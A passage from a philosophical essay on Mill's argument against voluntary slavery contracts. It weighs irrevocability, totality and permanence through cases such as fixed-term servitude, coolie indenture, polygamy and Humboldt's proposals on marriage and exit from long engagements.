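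Mill has a better answer to Doerflinger, because Mill's conclusion is about a contract. The matching case is a patient who agrees on Monday that a doctor will end his life on Friday, then changes his mind on Thursday. No court should hold him to the agreement, and supporters of assisted dying would readily agree. Applied to death, Mill's argument supports the patient's right to back out until the last moment, but it gives nobody a reason to stop him if he still wants to go ahead.

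Doerflinger needs a much stronger conclusion, since he wants the law to forbid doctors to assist suicide. To prevent a suicide, the state would have to restrain the person, or those helping him, while he still wants to die. Mill lets the official seize the traveller at the unsafe bridge because the traveller "does not desire to fall into the river", but that isn't true of someone who means to jump.

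### Wrong, or only unprotected?

Neither form of the reading shows that the steward does wrong by offering to sell himself. The purposive form shows only that he can't invoke the liberty principle to make society uphold the sale, not that the principle forbids the sale. This weaker conclusion may still be enough for Mill.

When a slave runs away, the master wants the authorities to bring him back by force. On Mill's view, anyone who proposes coercion must justify it. Someone enforcing an ordinary contract can argue that the other party bound himself freely, and that respecting his freedom includes letting him do so. If the purposive form is right, the master can't use this argument to enforce slavery. He may have a good claim to get his money back, but a court can order repayment without ordering anyone into slavery. Unless the master has another argument for using force, the court should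 leave the runaway alone.

A court that reasons this way only has to say that the master hasn't justified using force against the runaway. It doesn't have to say that slavery is bad for the runaway or that he was confused when he signed. So this reading is easier to reconcile with the ban on paternalism than the freedom-maximizing reading is, and it doesn't need the soft paternalist's doubts about the steward's consent. It also explains why Mill wants the contract to be void but doesn't propose to punish anyone for making it, since punishment would be further coercion that someone would have to justify.

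The reading fits some of Mill's other remarks less well. He introduces the slavery contract as an example of an engagement that is "injurious" to those who make it, but the purposive form of the argument doesn't depend on the injury. In the *Principles*, he objects to irrevocable engagements because people are poor judges of their distant interests, and doesn't suggest that their freedom defeats itself. It would be surprising if he had relied on a different argument in *On Liberty*. More probably, he thought that the sale both defeated the purpose of liberty and hurt the seller, and didn't ask which of these points his argument needed.

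It is also unclear how far the reading extends beyond slavery. The logical form applies only to giving up freedom altogether, but the purposive form could cover lesser cases if a person can partly defeat the purpose of her freedom. Coverture is a plausible example, because a wife in Mill's England kept some choices but lost control over much of her life. The professor who lets a donor choose half her topics is a more doubtful example.

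The five-year slave is harder to classify. He will be free again after his term, so he hasn't given up all future use of his liberty. But for five years someone else will direct his whole life, and if he wants to leave after a month, the master will ask a court to send him back. Whether the purposive form makes his contract void depends on whether Mill's main objection is that a slave can never leave or that his master controls everything he does.

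## Permanent or complete: which feature makes the contract void

Whether the five-year slave's contract is void depends on what Mill found objectionable in slavery. A slave can't leave (irrevocability), and his master controls nearly everything he does (totality). A slave for life also has no release date (permanence). Mill's example has all three features, so we can't tell from it which of them his argument depends on.

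Mill's wording supports both answers. His point about evidence concerns whether the seller can leave, while his distinction between limiting one's freedom and resigning it concerns how much the seller gives up. His remark that the seller "foregoes any future use" of his liberty fits either answer, because a man keeps some future use of his liberty if his service ends after five years or covers only his working hours.

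### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the steward agrees to obey his master in everything for the rest of his life, but may leave whenever he likes. Mill does not object to this arrangement, because each day the steward stays is further evidence that it suits him. Ten says that his version of Mill's argument doesn't stop anyone from becoming another person's slave for life. It supports only the law's refusal to recognise a contract for perpetual slavery.

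Totality does no harm in the steward's case because he can leave. A promise that he can drop at any time doesn't bind him, so a court has nothing to enforce or declare void. The case therefore doesn't show that totality would be harmless in a binding promise.

Mill accepts ordinary binding contracts, so irrevocability can't be the whole objection either. It must also depend on how long the contract binds a man, how much of his life it covers, or what happens to him if he leaves. A builder who walks off a job, for example, usually has to pay for the loss he causes, whereas the authorities bring a runaway slave back by force.

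A man can also lose a single freedom for ever, as the baker does when he promises never to open a shop in Leeds. In Lovett's simpler example, someone who sells a valuable painting can never again decide where it hangs, and can't reclaim it just because he misses it, but nobody thinks the sale is void.

The case is harder if the freedom given up matters more. Suppose a man accepts £5,000 from his brother in return for promising never to marry. He keeps all his other freedoms, but Mill could hardly want a court to stop the wedding if he later falls in love. Mill doubts that people should ever be denied all liberty to withdraw from a promise, unless it concerns money. Still, a right to withdraw doesn't make the contract void from the start, and the brother could reasonably ask for his money back. So permanence can matter even when a contract falls far short of slavery, but it may call for a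 milder remedy than voiding the contract.

The five-year slave, by contrast, loses nearly all his freedom, but only temporarily. On some ways of counting, he may even have more freedom over his whole life as a result. If only permanence makes the contract void, his contract is valid, and a court should send him back if he runs away in the second month.

A rule against only permanent slavery would also be easy to evade, since a buyer could ask for fifty years instead of life and hold a thirty-year-old seller until he was eighty. If the rule treated fifty years as permanent for practical purposes, someone would have to decide how many years are too many. The limit can't depend on length alone, because a fifty-year lease on a warehouse is acceptable. It must also depend partly on what the tenant or the slave has to do during those years, and therefore on how complete the buyer's control is.

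A monk who vows obedience for life may give up about as much as a slave does. He lets his superior decide where he lives and what work he does, and he means the vow to be permanent. But a modern civil court won't return him to the monastery if he leaves, so legally he is like the steward who may leave at will. In medieval England, royal officers could arrest a runaway monk and take him back. Mill's argument would count against enforcing the vow in that way, even if its wording were identical.

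The public has no right to enforce the vow either. Suppose a nun leaves her convent and everyone in her village agrees to deny her work and lodging until she returns. On Mill's view, the villagers may think badly of her and avoid her company, but they may not try to force her back.

Enlistment looks worse than the vow, since a soldier on a ten-year engagement has to go where his officers send him, perhaps to his death, and commits a crime if he leaves. But society can give a reason for holding him that a master can't give for holding a slave. In his first chapter, Mill lists a fair share in the common defence among the things that society may compel a person to do for others. This reason doesn't depend on the soldier's own good or his signature, though ten years in a peacetime garrison may be more than a fair share.

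| Arrangement | Can the person leave? | How long does it last? | How much of life does it cover? | On Mill's argument, may a court hold him to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery contract | No | Life | Nearly all | No |
| Lifelong service at will | On any day | As long as he likes | Nearly all | There is nothing to enforce |
| Slavery for a fixed term | Not before the term ends | Five years | Nearly all | Depends on which feature matters |
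| Promise never to open a bakery in Leeds | No | Life | One trade in one town | Probably |
| Religious vow of obedience | In law, but not in conscience | Life | Nearly all | Probably not |
| Enlistment | Not before the term ends | Ten years | Nearly all | Perhaps, for the sake of others |

Mill doesn't apply the slavery argument to the vow or to enlistment, so the answers about them are inferences from his general principles. The fixed-term slave is the most useful case because the contract is void under a rule about totality but not under a rule about permanence.

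### Ten's renewable contract

Ten thinks slavery differs from other exchanges of freedom because the slave gives up his freedom "completely and permanently". He doesn't say whether either feature alone would be enough.

Ten describes a sort of slavery contract that he thinks courts should enforce. It comes up for renewal at frequent intervals, so the slave gets regular chances to leave. It also limits what the master may demand without the slave's consent at the time, so the master no longer has complete control. Ten's verdict may well be right, but because the contract changes both things at once, we can't tell from it whether the renewals or the limits made the contract acceptable.

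His main argument, that enforcing the contract would help one man to harm another who no longer consents, doesn't settle which feature makes the contract void either. It also applies to a slave who comes to detest his work two years into a five-year contract. Ten could reply that three more years of harm are less serious than thirty, and may not outweigh the advantages of making people keep their contracts. This is reasonable, but then length matters only because it adds to the harm, and two years in a lead mine might do more harm than twenty in a library.

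Pérez Salazar summarizes Ten's position as the view that people have a right to make mistakes but can't give up the chance to correct them. The five-year slave hasn't given up that chance for good, since he can correct some of his mistakes later, including any wish to sign on again. But he can't correct the mistake of signing his current contract, because he has to serve out the term.

### The letter to Henry George

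The best evidence that Mill didn't think slavery had to be permanent is his letter of 23 October 1869 to Henry George, an American economist later famous for proposing a single tax on land. George had written a newspaper article on the Chinese in California and asked for Mill's opinion. Pérez Salazar dates the letter to 1871, but this must be a mistake, because George published it in an Oakland newspaper in November 1869.

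Mill told George that there should be "the most stringent laws" against bringing Chinese immigrants to America as coolies, under contracts "binding them to the service of particular persons". He called all such obligations compulsory labour, and therefore slavery. He knew that the contracts were already legally invalid and that people made them anyway. He suggested telling the immigrants that they weren't legally bound, and thought it would help even more to make entering into such a contract a penal offence.

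"Coolie", now an offensive word, was a common nineteenth-century name for indentured labourers from Asia. Hui and Kambhampati (2024), in *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century*, describe the Indian system, which developed as a substitute for slavery on British colonial plantations. About two million Indians emigrated to the colonies between 1834 and 1917. A worker signed a contract before leaving home, typically for about five years. He received a fixed wage of 8 to 20 shillings a month, plus lodging and cooking supplies, and his employer promised him a passage home at the end. Until then he couldn't change employers or move elsewhere. The terms for Chinese workers in America may have differed, but Pérez Salazar says they too served a fixed term, after which they could go home or settle.

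Schwan (2013), in *J. S. Mill on Coolie Labour and Voluntary Slavery*, argues that the letter is a problem for the standard interpretations of Mill's argument. They assume that he objected to voluntary slavery partly because the decision is permanent, but he also called coolie contracts slavery, and those weren't permanent. Schwan offers a revised interpretation. Any successful revision has to explain what slavery for life and a five-year labour contract have in common that made Mill object to both.

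In the letter, Mill gives slavery as his reason for wanting strict laws, so the word is more than a passing insult. One could still argue that he was using it loosely, since opponents of indenture often compared indenture to slavery. Hui and Kambhampati quote the abolitionist Lord Brougham, who called it slave trading, and Robert Peel, who thought it "very little removed" from slavery. Mill also used the word freely elsewhere. By Pérez Salazar's count, "slave" and "slavery" appear seventy times in *The Subjection of Women*.

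A soft paternalist could reply instead that Mill may have had in mind recruits who hadn't properly consented to their contracts. Hui and Kambhampati report that recruits in India often didn't know where they were going or for how long. According to one witness before an official committee, men bound for Mauritius thought they would be away for two months, when they were leaving their families for five years. But Mill condemns "all such obligations", not just those obtained by fraud, and he doesn't mention deception about the work or the length of the term.

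Mill's proposal for a criminal penalty is harder to use as evidence, because he had another reason for it. He told George that large-scale Chinese immigration was bound to lower American workers' wages, and he expected that without coolie contracts too few immigrants would come to do much damage. The penalty would therefore have protected other people, which the liberty principle can allow. Pérez Salazar reports that Mill thought the harm to America would be slight, but Mill was assuming that few workers would come. His worry about wages gives some support to Pérez Salazar's view that Mill's case against servitude was partly about the labour market. But that worry was about cheap competition, and it would apply equally to immigrants who were free to quit.

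So the letter shows that Mill was willing to call a temporary contract slavery, but not that he would have punished someone for selling himself where nobody else's wages were at stake. A coolie couldn't leave until his five years were up, and until then his staying was no better evidence of what suited him than a slave's would be. Schwan's objection therefore counts against the view that permanence makes the contract void, but Mill may still have objected to both contracts because they were irrevocable while they lasted.

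### Polygamy and the freedom to leave

Mill's tolerance of polygamy among the Mormons of Utah, in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, is evidence on the other side. He called polygamy "a direct infraction" of the principle of liberty because it riveted "the chains of one half of the community" and freed the other half from matching obligations. He still opposed suppressing it, since the women had married as voluntarily as other wives did, and he thought it understandable that many would rather be one of several wives than remain unmarried.

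Lovett points out that Mill's tolerance depended on the women being free to leave the community. Lovett concludes that, apart from slavery, Mill consistently allows consensual domination in *On Liberty* as long as the consent is genuine and revocable.

Mill's treatment of Mormon marriage suggests that he did not think totality was enough to condemn an arrangement. By his own account, the marriages put the wives in chains that were meant to last, yet he did not want them stopped. He objected more strongly to a labour contract that ended after a few years. The most obvious difference is that the labourer couldn't leave during his term, whereas Mill tolerated the marriages only if the wives were free to leave.

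The comparison isn't exact, because Mill was asking whether other people should suppress polygamy in Utah, not whether a court should return a runaway wife to her husband. Tolerating the marriages is more like letting the steward serve his master than like enforcing a contract against him. This helps explain why Mill could condemn polygamy so harshly and still leave it alone, as he would presumably have left alone a willing slave whose master had no legal hold on him.

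Permission to leave can also be of little use. A wife may be allowed to go but have to abandon her children and cross a desert without money. Similarly, a slave might be allowed to buy his release for a thousand pounds but never have been paid. If staying is to count as evidence of continued choice, leaving has to be reasonably easy, because a woman who stays only to keep her children hasn't shown that the marriage suits her. Mill's condition is therefore more demanding than it first appears, unless he meant only that the Mormons must not keep anyone by force.

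### The kindly master

The freedom to leave can't explain why slavery is worse than other engagements that are hard to get out of, though it seems to matter a great deal. Lovett describes someone who has children, buys a large house, takes a well-paid job with long hours to support the family, and then buys expensive cars to get to the job. Each decision is reasonable, and some are irreversible, but together they might leave him with no more freedom from interference than a slave. If slavery were wrong because it takes a person below some minimum of freedom, the state should also stop him from getting there in small steps. Lovett says that people would then have to show in public that each new obligation wouldn't push them below the minimum, which Mill would have hated.

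Lovett allows that Mill could have avoided the problem by holding that some core freedoms can't be given up. But Mill would have needed a separate argument for this, and Lovett doesn't find one in the slavery passage.

Part of the answer is that the overworked father can sell the house and look for an easier job. He can't stop being a father, but he owes that obligation to his children, and Mill would let society enforce it for their sake. However many obligations he has, no single person is in charge of him. His bank, for example, can demand a monthly payment but can't tell him when to go to bed.

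Lovett would explain this difference by domination, which is subjection to another person's unchecked power, whether or not that person uses it. His best example is a kindly master who rarely gives orders. If freedom is just the absence of interference, this master's slave may be freer than the father with the mortgage, and someone with bad enough alternatives might even gain freedom by becoming his slave. Lovett thinks this conclusion must be wrong, and attributes it to the idea of liberty that Mill took from Jeremy Bentham and William Paley. According to Lovett, the more usual view before them was that a person is free if he is independent of anyone else's arbitrary power. On that view, the slave is unfree as soon as he signs, even if his master never interferes with him.

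The kindly master's power is also one-sided. Pérez Salazar points out that the slave can't choose to become free again, while the master can free him at any time and can decide as time goes on what the contract requires.

Lovett argues that Mill himself needed the idea of domination in *The Subjection of Women*, published in 1869, the same year as the letter to George. In *On Liberty*, Lovett says, Mill had implied that it would be enough to let unhappy wives leave. In the later book he wanted to change the terms of marriage, even if women accepted the existing ones. Defenders of those terms said that women consented to them. Mill replied that girls learned from childhood to live for others, and that women had few ways of supporting themselves or gaining social standing outside marriage. A woman could reasonably choose marriage in that situation, but her choice didn't show that a husband's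 power was acceptable.

Mill also rejected the excuse that most husbands treated their wives well. He said that kindness in practice was no "apology for despotism" and showed only that human nature could resist even the worst institutions. Lovett thinks this was the right answer to those who defend a kindly master, but that Mill could not consistently give it if liberty is only non-interference. When Mill argued for equality directly, he appealed to its benefits, such as a better upbringing for children and twice as many people for society to draw talent from. Lovett asks whether we should change our minds about equality if it turned out to do more harm than good, and thinks we plainly shouldn't.

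Lovett is right that a definition of liberty as non-interference doesn't capture what is wrong with belonging to a kindly master. But Mill's objection need not rest on that definition. A slave whose comfort depends on his master's mood will probably learn to watch that mood. He may laugh at the master's jokes, keep his opinions to himself and avoid wanting anything that would cause trouble. He can be left alone all day and still not develop a character of his own, and Mill regarded having one as one of the main ingredients of a good life. So a utilitarian like Mill can object to power that the master never uses, though his objection depends on how people in the slave's position tend to behave. Lovett wants an objection that would hold even for a slave whom the power didn't affect.

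Domination has two problems as an account of what Mill meant in the slavery passage. Mill writes there only about what the seller gives up, and says nothing about the master or what he might do with his power. He also clearly saw that Mormon wives were in chains, yet he didn't think this was enough to justify suppressing the marriages.

These problems are smaller if the freedom to leave is part of what keeps another person's power in check. Lovett's description of married women in Mill's time mentions both the lack of effective limits on a husband's power and the obstacles to leaving him. If the steward can find another job by the end of the week, the master may still give any order he likes, but he has to consider whether the steward will put up with it. If the steward can't leave, the same orders are much more threatening. Domination is therefore not entirely separate from irrevocability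 and totality, since a person is usually dominated when someone else controls most of his life and he can't get away.

### The combination and its costs

The rule that best fits the cases is that a contract is void if it puts nearly all of a person's life under someone else's direction and he can't leave while it lasts, even if it doesn't last for life. Under this rule, the steward may serve at will and the baker's promise may stand, but nobody may force the five-year slave to return. The rule also fits Mill's tolerance of polygamy on condition that the wives could leave, and it explains why he could call a temporary contract slavery. Permanence makes such a contract worse, because the slave for life never gets another chance.

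The combination doesn't separate the soldier from the slave. To tell them apart, one has to add either that the soldier serves to protect others or that his officers' power is limited. A captain who answers to military law and can't make his men dig his private garden doesn't dominate them as a slave-owner would. If he can do whatever he likes with them and nobody will hear their complaints, the comparison with slavery is much more serious.

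This rule goes beyond what Mill wrote in *On Liberty*. The five-year slave hasn't given up "any future use" of his liberty, at least if those words mean all the years to come. Extending the argument to him depends heavily on the evidence strand and on a private letter Mill wrote ten years after the book came out. Someone who prefers to stay close to the published passage can say, as Ten does, that Mill's argument covers only perpetual slavery. But then the argument gives no reason to object when a court sends a man back to finish five years of slavery, or perhaps twenty, and the letter looks like a separate opinion about immigration.

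If irrevocability alone made a contract void, Mill would have to reject ordinary contracts too. Hui and Kambhampati borrow Robert Steinfeld's distinction between two ideas of free labour. On the first, a worker is free to bind himself irrevocably, with criminal penalties if he leaves. On the second, he can quit at any time, and nobody can use criminal penalties to keep him in the job. Hui and Kambhampati think Mill was arguing against the first idea. He did oppose its most extreme form, but he didn't say that every worker must be free to leave without paying for the damage.

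Totality alone is too broad a test. A law against handing over nearly all of one's choices would apply to the willing steward and the monk, and would have given Mill a reason to suppress polygamy. Of the proposed features, domination best explains why a kind master is still a master. But if domination alone justified interference even when people could leave, the law would have to break up arrangements that Mill wanted to tolerate, and officials would have to decide how much power one adult may have over another who wants to stay.

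The combined rule also has a vague boundary, because courts would have to decide what counts as nearly the whole of a life. The coolie contract is a hard case. The worker had wages and a release date, and his employer didn't own him, but the contract fixed where he lived and whom he worked for. If that is enough to void the contract, the rule may also cover a live-in servant who can't leave her employer's house for two years. If it isn't, either Mill exaggerated when he called the coolie contract slavery or the rule omits something he cared about.

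Poor people would also lose some opportunities under this rule. Hui and Kambhampati report David Galenson's argument that migrants signed indentures because they couldn't pay for the voyage themselves. An employer would advance the fare only if he could be sure of getting it back through their work. If courts had refused to hold the workers to their terms, some would have stayed at home in worse poverty. Courts could instead treat the fare as an ordinary debt. The worker could then leave a bad employer and repay the money from his wages elsewhere, which fits Mill's special treatment of agreements about money. But employers would charge more for the risk, and might still refuse to lend to the poorest migrants.

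## How long a person may be bound: Humboldt, Mill and marriage

Mill thought his reasons for voiding a slavery contract also applied, with a milder result, to more common engagements such as marrying, joining a firm or agreeing to work somewhere for years. He thought such an engagement could be valid when the parties made it, but that they should perhaps always have some liberty to withdraw unless it concerned money.

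Mill considers how free people should be to withdraw from an engagement by discussing a proposal by Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar and statesman whose essay he had already quoted with admiration. He accepts most of Humboldt's conclusion but thinks Humboldt overlooked the people who come to depend on an engagement.

### Humboldt's proposal

Humboldt, in *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, argues that the state should protect people's security and otherwise leave them alone. He wrote the book in 1791, as a young man, but trouble with the German censors delayed its full publication until 1852, after his death. Joseph Coulthard's English translation followed in 1854. According to the *Editor's Introduction* to a later edition, Mill began to consider writing *On Liberty* at about this time.

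Humboldt believed that a person's highest aim is to develop all his powers into a harmonious whole, which requires freedom and varied experience. He argues from this belief in Chapter 11 of *The Sphere and Duties of Government* that the state has two duties concerning contracts. It must enforce them, because nobody is secure if people can take back what they have handed over. But it must also make some contracts easier to leave, so that "a moment's want of reflection" doesn't hold back a person's development for years.

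Humboldt distinguished void contracts from criminal ones nearly seventy years before *On Liberty*. He says that the state should not enforce a slavery contract, because the seller makes himself a tool for someone else's designs. Nor should it enforce promises to feel or believe something, which nobody has the power to guarantee. The parties may still carry out these agreements for as long as they are both willing. The state should forbid an agreement only if it endangers other people's rights.

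He then sorts valid contracts by how far they reach into a person's life:

- A contract that only transfers things, such as the sale of a horse, binds for good.
- A contract for personal service that narrowly restricts someone's liberty binds for a period set by the state. Until then, neither party may leave without the other's consent. Afterwards the contract lapses unless they renew it.
- A relationship that shapes a person's whole existence and depends on his feelings, such as marriage, should leave each party free to go at any time without giving reasons.

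Humboldt thinks people should be held to the sale of a horse, because trade would suffer if sellers could change their minds and because keeping one's word is good for one's judgement and strength of character. Losing a horse may also be inconvenient, but it seldom saps a person's energy. Being forced to work for someone or live with him does far more damage, in his view, because it harms "man's noblest powers". He adds that the other party loses less by letting a reluctant person go, since a personal relationship depends on both people still wanting it.

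This last point is true of a tutor or a business partner, but coal is just as useful if the miner hated digging it. In the miner's case, Humboldt has to rely on the harm that forced labour does to the worker.

### Why the parties can't waive the limit

Under Humboldt's rule, a worker can't agree in advance to give up his right to leave when the period ends. Humboldt expects the objection that this right is a benefit people may decline. He answers that a worker may still serve for life, and that the rule only prevents an employer from holding a worker who has changed his mind. He also says that long personal engagements "differ only in degree" from slavery. Finding exactly when one person has become another's tool would mean examining each case, so society has to draw a general line.

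The first answer is inadequate because it would be little comfort to the man who needed money for his brother's treatment. Nobody would pay him unless he could bind himself. A better reason for the rule is that if workers could waive the limit, employers would put a waiver in every contract, and the poorest workers would have to sign it. But the rule would also deprive some people who bargained freely of a power they wanted.

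Humboldt's idea that the difference is one of degree is more useful. If a contract is void only when it covers nearly all of a person's life, a court seems to have to choose in borderline cases between voiding the contract and enforcing all of it. Humboldt's scheme allows intermediate remedies, since the court can make a contract easier to leave the more of a person's life it covers. This also helps to explain how Mill could extend his reasons beyond slavery without undoing every long-term commitment.

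### Marriage and inclination

In the third chapter of *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, Humboldt argues that the state should withdraw from marriage entirely and leave couples to make their own contracts. He still thinks the uninterrupted union of one man and one woman is best for population, and that love leads people to raise children and share a household without being told to. But marriage "depends wholly on inclination", and the state can use law only to command. When it tries to force people's feelings, he says, it pushes them further in the wrong direction.

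The later chapter requires the state always to grant "unconditional release" from a relationship like marriage, even though the earlier chapter may seem to let a couple bind themselves for life by their own contract. The two chapters are consistent if the state's withdrawal from marriage includes refusing to hold anyone in it by force.

Humboldt considers the fear that families would fall apart, and replies that "just where law has imposed no fetters, morality most surely binds". He says experience often shows this, but gives no examples. He also sets aside local circumstances, because he is writing about people and states in general.

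Humboldt assumes that the husband manages the family's outside affairs and the wife looks after the home. If she has no income, a right to leave is less useful to her than to him, and his right to leave may be a threat to her. The law could make this worse. Pérez Salazar quotes Mill's account that an English wife who left her husband could take "neither her children nor anything which is rightfully her own". In *On Liberty*, Mill says that the cure for husbands' nearly despotic power is to give wives the same rights and legal protection as everyone else.

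### Mill's reply to Humboldt

Mill complains that Humboldt states his conclusion without discussing the premises. This is unfair, since Humboldt gives several grounds for it. But Mill is right that Humboldt says very little about what the person who leaves may owe to others. His reply runs as follows:

1. If both parties want to end an engagement that concerns nobody else, they should be able to release each other.
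2. If only one wants to end it, he may have encouraged the other, by a promise or just by his conduct, to build plans on his carrying on. He then has moral obligations to her that "may possibly be overruled, but cannot be ignored".
3. The engagement may also have affected third parties or, in the case of marriage, brought them into existence. Both parties have obligations to these people, and separating may change how they can meet them.
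4. None of this requires anyone to keep the engagement "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party".
5. So these obligations should make little difference to a person's legal freedom to leave, but they make a great difference to his moral freedom.

Suppose a woman gives up a good job in Edinburgh to help her husband build a shop in Carlisle, and ten years later he wants to leave her. She can't get her old job back. Mill's second step means he has to take her loss into account, even if he never explicitly promised to stay. It doesn't mean a court should make him go on living with her.

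The children's claims work in a similar way. Children need food and care, which a parent can often provide from another house, so the law can make him support them without keeping him married. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Mill says that it is no tyranny to make a man support his children by compulsory labour, if nothing else works. This differs from the slavery contracts he opposes because the labour is for the children's sake and limited to their support.

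Mill says people usually discussed divorce "as if the interest of children was everything, and that of grown persons nothing", but he wanted both to count. A parent who leaves without giving proper weight to the children's interests is "morally responsible for the wrong", even if the law allows it.

It is less clear what society may do about such a wrong. On Mill's principles, people who harm others may face social as well as legal penalties, so the husband's neighbours could blame him for walking out and leaving his family penniless. But if they shunned everyone who divorced, public opinion could keep people married as effectively as the law. Pérez Salazar thinks polite society's disapproval was probably one reason Harriet Taylor, whom Mill later married, did not divorce her first husband. If nobody has to keep an engagement regardless of how unhappy it makes him, neighbours can fairly blame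 a man for how he leaves his marriage, but they shouldn't make it impossible for him to leave.

Mill also differs slightly from Humboldt on the law. Mill reports that Humboldt thinks obligations to others should make no difference to a person's legal freedom to leave, while Mill himself thinks they should not make "much". He doesn't say what difference he would allow. Requiring a few months' notice would fit, as would requiring parents to settle how to support their children before the divorce takes effect, but making the couple wait ten years would not.

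### Money or money's worth

Mill doesn't explain why engagements about money are an exception. Humboldt's reasons for enforcing transfers of things would justify it, since a borrower who has to repay a loan can still decide where to live and what work to do.

The exception has to be narrow, however, because almost every job relates to money, and so does a slavery contract with a price. If payment were enough to bring an engagement under the exception, Mill would have taken back what he had just said about slavery. The exception makes more sense if it covers a duty to pay money or hand over goods, but not a duty to serve.

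Suppose a singer takes £1,000 in advance for ten concerts and quits after four. A court could order her to return £600, and perhaps to cover the theatre's other losses, but it couldn't make her sing. This leaves her free to quit only if she can pay what she owes. If the contract made her owe £100,000 for each missed concert, she would be free to stop singing only in theory.

### Mill on divorce and release

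Pérez Salazar describes Mill's earliest known discussion of divorce, a private essay that Mill wrote for Harriet Taylor, probably in 1832, when the two had fallen in love but she was married to someone else. Mill argued that marriage should be left, like other relations, "to depend for its continuance upon the wishes of the contracting parties". He gave a strong passion for a third person as one ground for divorce. He had an obvious interest in the conclusion, and may have hoped to persuade Taylor to divorce. But he went on criticising irrevocable marriage in print, where he had less to gain.

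The *Principles*, where marriage is the main example, allows a stricter system. If the law upholds perpetual engagements at all, Mill wants it to take every possible precaution to ensure that people enter them with "foresight and deliberation". Since the law won't let the parties revoke the engagement themselves, he thinks it should release them "on a sufficient case being made out before an impartial authority".

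He doesn't say what the precautions at the start should be. In *On Liberty*, Mill approves of requiring signatures and witnesses for contracts, mainly as evidence in case of a dispute. These formalities may show that a couple married, but not that they thought about it first. A waiting period would do more to encourage foresight. Mill also accepts laws that forbid people to marry unless they can support a family, but to protect the children and other workers, whose wages he thought overpopulation would lower.

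Precautions such as a year to think it over do little for a woman who marries because she can't support herself alone, since they don't give her another way to live. In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill calls marriage "the destination appointed by society for women".

Release by an authority also differs greatly from the 1832 essay, where the parties' wishes were enough. Mill may have changed his mind, but the *Principles* doesn't show that he did. He recommends this release only if the law denies people the power to revoke, so it could be the least he would accept rather than the system he preferred. By 1859 he was close to Humboldt on the legal question. Pérez Salazar notes that Mill declined to discuss divorce in detail in *The Subjection of Women*. So we know that he opposed marriages nobody could leave, but not exactly what procedure he wanted.

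### Three ways out

Humboldt and Mill together suggest three ways to let people out of a long engagement: a fixed term, exit at will, and release by an authority when someone shows good cause. British law has a version of each for business partners. *Terminating the partnership*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that under the Partnership Act 1890, a partner in a firm with no fixed term can end the partnership at any time by giving notice. If there is an agreement, the partner can give notice according to its terms. A court can also dissolve a partnership.

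The differences are easier to see in a single case. Suppose a small island has no doctor. Its council pays £60,000 for Nora's medical training, and she promises to be the island's doctor for twenty years. She is on call most nights and can't go away unless she finds a replacement. A couple with a sick child move to the island because she is there. After six years Nora is miserable and wants to leave, but the council wants her to stay.

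Nora's contract seems to belong in Humboldt's middle group, since it closely restricts her liberty but doesn't reach as far into her life as a marriage would. Suppose the state limits contracts like hers to eight years, or lets her leave at will if she repays £3,000 of her training costs for each of the fourteen years she won't serve.

| Device | When can Nora leave? | What does she have to show? | What can the island rely on? |
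|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of eight years | In two years | Nothing | Two more years of service |
| Exit at will, with repayment | After reasonable notice | Nothing | The notice period and £42,000 |
| Release on cause shown | When a tribunal agrees | A sufficient reason | Fourteen more years, unless she has such a reason |

With a fixed term, everyone knows when it ends, so the council can look for another doctor in good time, and Nora can leave without explaining herself to anyone. But for the next two years her staying doesn't show that the job suits her, and even if it is ruining her health, she is still bound until the term ends. Humboldt says that the length of the term should depend on the work and on how severely it restricts the worker, which is sensible but doesn't give legislators a specific limit. His scheme might even allow the coolie contracts that Mill called slavery.

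Renewal is another weak point. If Nora lives in a council house, the council can tell her in the eighth year to sign again or move out, and a series of short contracts could keep her there for life. A fixed term would also suit marriage poorly. If marriages lapsed every five years, an unhappy wife might have to wait four years to leave, while a husband could let the marriage lapse just after his wife had given up her job to have a baby.

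Being free to leave at any time suits Nora much better. If she stays, the council has some reason to think the job is bearable, and because she can leave, it has a reason to treat her well. American judges discussed a similar rule for business partners. The opinion in *Bishop v. Breckles*, an 1840 case in the New York Court of Chancery, quotes an earlier judge's view that partners who agree to stay together for seven years may still separate the next day. The one who leaves must pay damages for breaking the agreement.

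A nineteenth-century law article, *Power of Partners to Withdraw*, objects that the law shouldn't encourage a partner to leave without just cause after expressly agreeing to stay, and calls a partner who does so "not only dishonorable but dishonest". Mill could agree that the partner behaves badly without concluding that the law should make him stay. And the law doesn't encourage people to break their word if it makes them pay for the losses they cause.

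If Nora owed the council nothing, it might never pay for anyone's training again. But £42,000 is a lot for a young doctor, and she might have to stay if the council could demand it on the day she left. She should be able to pay in instalments from her next job, and the council shouldn't be able to set a figure far above its loss. Even if she repays the council, the sick child still needs a doctor. The family probably has no contract with Nora, but Mill would say that she must consider them before she goes. She might give longer notice than the law requires, or help to find a successor.

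Release on cause shown gives the island the most security, while letting Nora leave if something goes badly wrong. She would probably win if the council had stopped paying her, and perhaps if her mother were dying on the mainland. But if she told the tribunal that she had come to hate the island, it might dismiss this as a bad year that would pass. Mill thought that ordinary people know their own feelings far better than outsiders can. This counts heavily against making Nora prove hers, and even more heavily against requiring such proof in a marriage, where the best reason for leaving may be that one person no longer loves the other.

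A tribunal also takes time and money. Pérez Salazar reports Mill's view that legal separation was a practical option for only a few well-off women. And if people need a good reason to leave, they have an incentive to blame each other. Solicitors Journal describes *Golstein v Bishop*, a 2013 partnership case in which the partners quarrelled over staff, accounts and earnings until they could hardly communicate, and each accused the other of breaking the agreement. A court ruling on who was right can't make such partners work well together.

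For Nora, letting her leave on notice with a manageable debt seems best, and it fits Mill's position in *On Liberty* most closely. A tribunal could still help decide how much she owes. Much the same is true of marriage, if the law also protects a poorer spouse and makes both parents support their children. A fixed term makes more sense when leaving suddenly would put other people in danger. A ship's engineer can't reasonably resign in the middle of the Atlantic, but that justifies holding him only until the ship reaches port.

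## From one person to a people: giving up self-government

Suppose a small republic has a million adult citizens and a brilliant harbour master, who rebuilt the port while the elected ministers quarrelled. His admirers propose to make him ruler for life, let him name his successor, and abolish elections. After a fair campaign, 600,000 citizens vote for the proposal and 400,000 vote against it. As a people, they seem to have done what the steward does when he sells himself.

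Mill doesn't discuss such a vote in *On Liberty*, but his slavery passage follows a remark that groups of people may settle by agreement whatever concerns only them. His argument therefore covers a group whose members all agree. If twelve friends start a farm, and eleven of them promise to obey the twelfth in everything for life, they have made eleven slavery contracts, and a court should refuse to enforce any of them. The republic is a harder case because 400,000 of its citizens didn't agree.

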